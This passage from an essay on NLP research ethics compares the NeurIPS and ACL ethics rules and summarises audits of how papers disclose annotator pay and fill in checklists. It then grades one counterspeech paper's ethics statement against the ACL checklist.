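- The consent process was inadequate, or the authors may have broken a dataset's copyright terms. The reviewer should raise this with the authors directly.

Signs that a team exploited its annotators can justify a full review, and so can traumatising material or work with a marginalised community.

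A paper like the one by Anik and colleagues could easily go unflagged. It has annotators, a misinformation dataset and no mention of consent from Reddit users, but all three are on the list of insufficient reasons to flag a paper. A reviewer might flag it for its HIV posts, since Alikhani and Prabhakaran mention the difficulty of removing identities from health data, but that depends on what precautions the authors describe.

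The ethics reviewers are meant to look for an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language. This is a reasonable way to use a small pool of reviewers, but it can't correct a bad norm. If most studies of Reddit posts ask nobody for consent, another study that doesn't ask will look normal. A team that posted machine-written replies to real people would be well outside the norm, so its paper should get a flag.

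### Duties to act and duties to report

A conference can tell researchers how to behave, or only tell them to describe how they behaved. A team that paid its annotators two dollars an hour and wrote this down would satisfy a duty to report but might break a duty to act. The two sets of rules differ considerably in this respect:

| Subject | NeurIPS code of ethics | ACL checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Act: pay at least the minimum hourly rate where the work takes place | Report: the amount, how the team estimated the time, and why the pay is fair |
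| Ethics review | Act: go through the institution's process, or an informal equivalent if it has none | Report: whether a board approved the study or exempted it |
| Consent | Act or report: ask for explicit consent, or explain why this was impossible | Report: whether and how the team got consent |
| Identifiable people | Act: minimise exposure of personal information unless the people have consented | Report: how the team looked for such information and removed it |
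| Instructions to annotators | No specific rule | Report: the full text, including any warnings |
| Misuse | Report the foreseeable consequences; release high-risk models with safeguards | Report: discuss the risks, or explain why not |

The checklist only collects information, but the ACL also has a code of ethics that binds its members, so they have duties to act.

NeurIPS's review rule covers direct interaction between people and "a technical system" as well as between people and researchers. A bot that answers posts on r/DebateVaccines clearly interacts with people, so its makers would have to go through their institution's review process. But if the university decides that the project involves no human subjects, they have complied, so the rule misses whatever review boards don't cover. People at institutions without a process can use an informal review by their own peers, who may be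 no more sceptical than the team.

The pay rule permits very low pay in poor countries, but it is enforceable in principle. NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate at any time, even after publication, and can withdraw a paper's published status or inform the researchers' institutions.

The ACL consent question covers "people whose data you're using", which seems to include the mother in the support forum. But the only example in the guidance concerns crowdworkers, so a team could answer "yes" after thinking only about its annotators. Another question fits her case better. If people can still be identified through a search, ACL Rolling Review expects the paper to discuss how someone could misuse the data and what the team has done about it. Any team that publishes Reddit posts verbatim should have to answer this question.

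The guidance separates harms that occur when a system works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when somebody abuses it. For a counterspeech tool, the first might be a forum full of automated replies, the second a false reassurance about chest pain, and the third an anti-vaccine group running the same program with different sources. The guidance lists disinformation and fake profiles among its examples of abuse.

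### What papers report about annotators

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited how much authors disclose about the people they employ. They searched papers from ACL conferences and their associated journal between 2018 and 2025 for terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", then had a language model read the candidates and fill in a form about each annotation task. The model found 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers. Counting tasks instead of papers makes sense because one paper may pay students to label posts and use volunteers to rate replies.

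Adding up their counts for the two periods gives the last column:

| What authors disclosed about pay | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 36.7% | 44.1% |
| Annotators were unpaid | 9.0% | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| Annotators were paid, no amount given | 10.3% | 16.2% | 14.5% |
| An exact amount | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |

For 56% of tasks, authors disclosed whether they paid annotators, but they gave a figure that a reader could judge for only 28%. The share of tasks with no information fell by about 26 percentage points after the checklist was introduced in 2022.

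Reporting was already improving before the checklist, so later gains cannot simply be credited to it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details that authors reported, then compared the later scores with what the trend before 2022 predicted. Scores rose slightly in 2022, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Scores kept rising afterwards, but more slowly than before.

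This doesn't show that the checklist failed. Four years is a short period to base a prediction on, and authors may already have been responding to the NeurIPS checklist of 2021. The score also covers many details besides pay, such as how annotators settled disagreements, so it could hide a real effect on pay. Crowdworkers' share of the tasks fell from 47% in the earlier period to 25% in the later one, and authors may find it easier to describe how they paid a few students.

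The model filled in the forms fairly reliably. On 41 papers that people had also read, it matched their agreed answer on whether the annotators were paid in 81% of tasks, while two people reading separately matched each other in 85%. The totals are probably too favourable, because the keyword search tends to find papers that emphasise human annotation, and the model had instructions to record annotators as unpaid when the authors did the work themselves, even if they never mentioned pay. The audit also measures only disclosure, so a team that wrote nothing about pay may have paid well.

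Authors less often reported who did the work, what those people earned and how the team checked it for evaluators of a model's output than for people who built datasets. Anik and colleagues do somewhat better, since they print instructions for both kinds of work, but they give one average wage for everybody.

None of the audit's 26 categories covers consent, warnings about distressing content or board approval, so the audit can't show whether authors have become more open about them.

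### What the published checklists contain

Since EMNLP 2025, a major ACL conference, organisers have published the completed Responsible NLP checklists of accepted papers, so anyone can compare an author's answers with the paper. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the checklists of all 1,809 papers in the main track and all 1,405 in Findings, which publishes accepted papers whose contribution is usually narrower. Each checklist has 23 entries, including a general question at the head of each group, for a total of 73,922 answers. They extracted the answers with a language model and found three errors in the 2,911 they checked by hand.

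They report that 53% of authors dismissed "potential risks or social impacts of their work". The figure comes from answers to one main-track question, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" They give no formula for it, but elsewhere they define compliance as answering "yes", so the 53% are presumably the authors who did not. They count only 223 "no" answers to this question, about 12% of main-track papers, so most of the 53% probably chose "not applicable".

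Authors can leave out a discussion of risks without denying that any exist. A paper on Finnish verb endings may have no risks worth a paragraph. "Not applicable" is harder to defend, because the question is mandatory for every submission and the authors could have answered "no" and explained that there were no risks worth discussing. Still, the figure is weak evidence of what Jinnath and Zhao call surface compliance, because authors who admit that they did not discuss risks are more honest than those who tick "yes" and point to an irrelevant section.

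Other results are better evidence that authors fill in the form carelessly:

- In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%), the answers contradicted one another. An author might answer "no" to using annotators and then "yes" to a question about how the team recruited them. The paper's abstract gives 6% instead, without explaining the difference.
- In 132 checklists, authors pointed to the same few sections again and again. The worst had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections.
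- Some authors who claimed to have discussed risks pointed to a section on limitations that dealt only with technical matters.
- Of 2,074 explanations for a "no", about 45% were either empty or no longer than ten words.

The last figure overstates the problem, because a short explanation can be good, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. Their method would count one of their own examples, "The artifacts are used with their original license", as inadequate because it has only eight words. The 213 empty explanations are a clearer failure. A confusing form can also cause contradictions, and Jinnath and Zhao sensibly propose that it should switch off the detailed questions when an author answers "no" to the general one.

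Authors answered "yes" much less often to the questions about annotators than to those about experiments, partly because many papers have no annotators. The audit covers accepted papers from one conference, and authors may have revised their papers after filling in the form. Jinnath and Zhao also linked the answers to the sections that authors cited, but did not systematically check whether those sections supported a "yes". That check would reveal the most about surface compliance.

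### The Texas paper marked against the checklist

Anik and colleagues posted their paper in July 2025. It names no conference, so they may never have had to complete the ACL checklist. The checklist's questions are still a useful test of the paper's ethics statement. Evidence in the main text or appendix also counts, as it does for authors who submit the checklist.

| Question | What the paper provides | What is missing |
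|---|---|---|
| Risks | Bias in language models; a general remark that machine-written replies can affect society | Misuse of the system; harm from wrong replies |
| Terms of the source | Reddit's API; an assurance that the data are public | Reddit's terms; a legal basis for using posts without consent |
| Identifiable people | An assurance that the team anonymised users and removed sensitive information | How it did this; whether a search can trace the posts |
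| Instructions | Guidelines for labelling posts and rating replies | Any warning about what the posts contain |
| Recruitment and pay | Five annotators with backgrounds in information science; an average of $15 an hour | How the team found them, where they live, and why the rate is fair |
| Consent | An assurance that annotators took part voluntarily | What they agreed to; anything about the Reddit users |
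| Ethics board | Nothing | Whether a board approved the study, exempted it or never saw it |

The statement is strongest in its commitment to openness about methods. The appendix lists the subreddits, keywords, prompts, model settings and graphics cards used. It also reports how often annotators agreed and how they settled disagreements, which many papers omit. A reader could rebuild most of the system from the appendix.

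Several other claims lack evidence. The team says that the study "follows the highest ethical standards" but names no standard. It says that "rules" keep the annotation fair but describes none apart from the labelling guidelines. It also says that it uses retrieval to address bias, but none of the experiments measures bias.

The claim that replies are not misleading is stronger than the team's results support. The full system's average score for factual accuracy was 0.91 out of 1 for HIV, 0.84 for Covid-19 and 0.79 for influenza. These scores measure only how well the replies match the retrieved evidence, but they show that the team could not *ensure* accuracy. It would have been true and more useful to say that the team tried to make the replies accurate and that they scored lowest on influenza.

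The omissions mostly concern people. An answer that no board reviewed the study would have been acceptable if the team had given a reason.

If the team had filled in the form, it could truthfully have ticked "yes" for most of these questions. One question is whether the paper discusses steps to protect identifiable people, and the ethics statement does mention anonymising users. Only someone who had read the detailed guidance would notice that the statement gives no method and ignores the problem of searching. A reviewer who counted ticks would probably think the paper did well.

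### Phrases and facts

Critics can fairly say that a checklist teaches authors which phrases to use. A team that treated its annotators badly can write "participation was voluntary" and "we anonymised the data" as easily as one that treated them well. Jinnath and Zhao describe ConfReady, a tool that uses a language model to help authors draft their checklist answers. This may save honest authors time, but it also means that a fluent answer no longer shows that anybody thought about the question.

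Authors also have an incentive to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao summarise an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Careful researchers probably have more to report and also write better papers, so the answers may not have influenced reviewers. But an author who hears about this result has a reason to avoid an honest "no", despite the assurances in the guidance.

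The best defence of the checklist is that outsiders can check the published answers. Jinnath and Zhao could find contradictory answers only because the organisers had released them, and anyone can repeat their work or look up the answers for a single paper. A researcher who falsely claims a board's approval now does so in a public document that colleagues and the university can read. Before 2022, most papers did not mention pay, and readers could not tell whether the authors had considered it.

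This defence works for some answers but not others. Readers can check whether a section exists and whether an hourly rate is above a local minimum wage, but they can't check whether an annotator felt free to stop, because only the annotators know that, and in the Texas project they are anonymous. Annotators are also unlikely to read the paper and may depend on the researchers for their next job, so they have the least power to object and gain the least from having the answers published.

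Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length for explanations. That would get rid of the empty ones, but it would also reward padding, particularly now that a model can supply fifty words on any subject. It would be better to replace questions that authors can answer with a phrase by questions that need a fact:

- What was the lowest hourly rate that anyone earned, including training time?
- What did annotators read about the content before they agreed?
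- Which board considered the study, and what did it decide?
- If someone pastes ten of the published posts into a search engine, how many lead to an account?

ACL Rolling Review tells authors that their first submission should not name the institution that reviewed their study, because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. Reviewers therefore see only a "yes" to the question about the board. Organisers could ask for the board's name and decision once they have accepted the paper and the authors' names are public.

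Organisers could also pick a few dozen accepted papers at random each year and ask for the documents behind the answers, such as the board's letter, the warning to annotators and a payment record with the names removed. The work would be manageable, since 30 papers would be about 1% of the total at a conference the size of EMNLP. All authors would know that they might be asked, even though most never would be.
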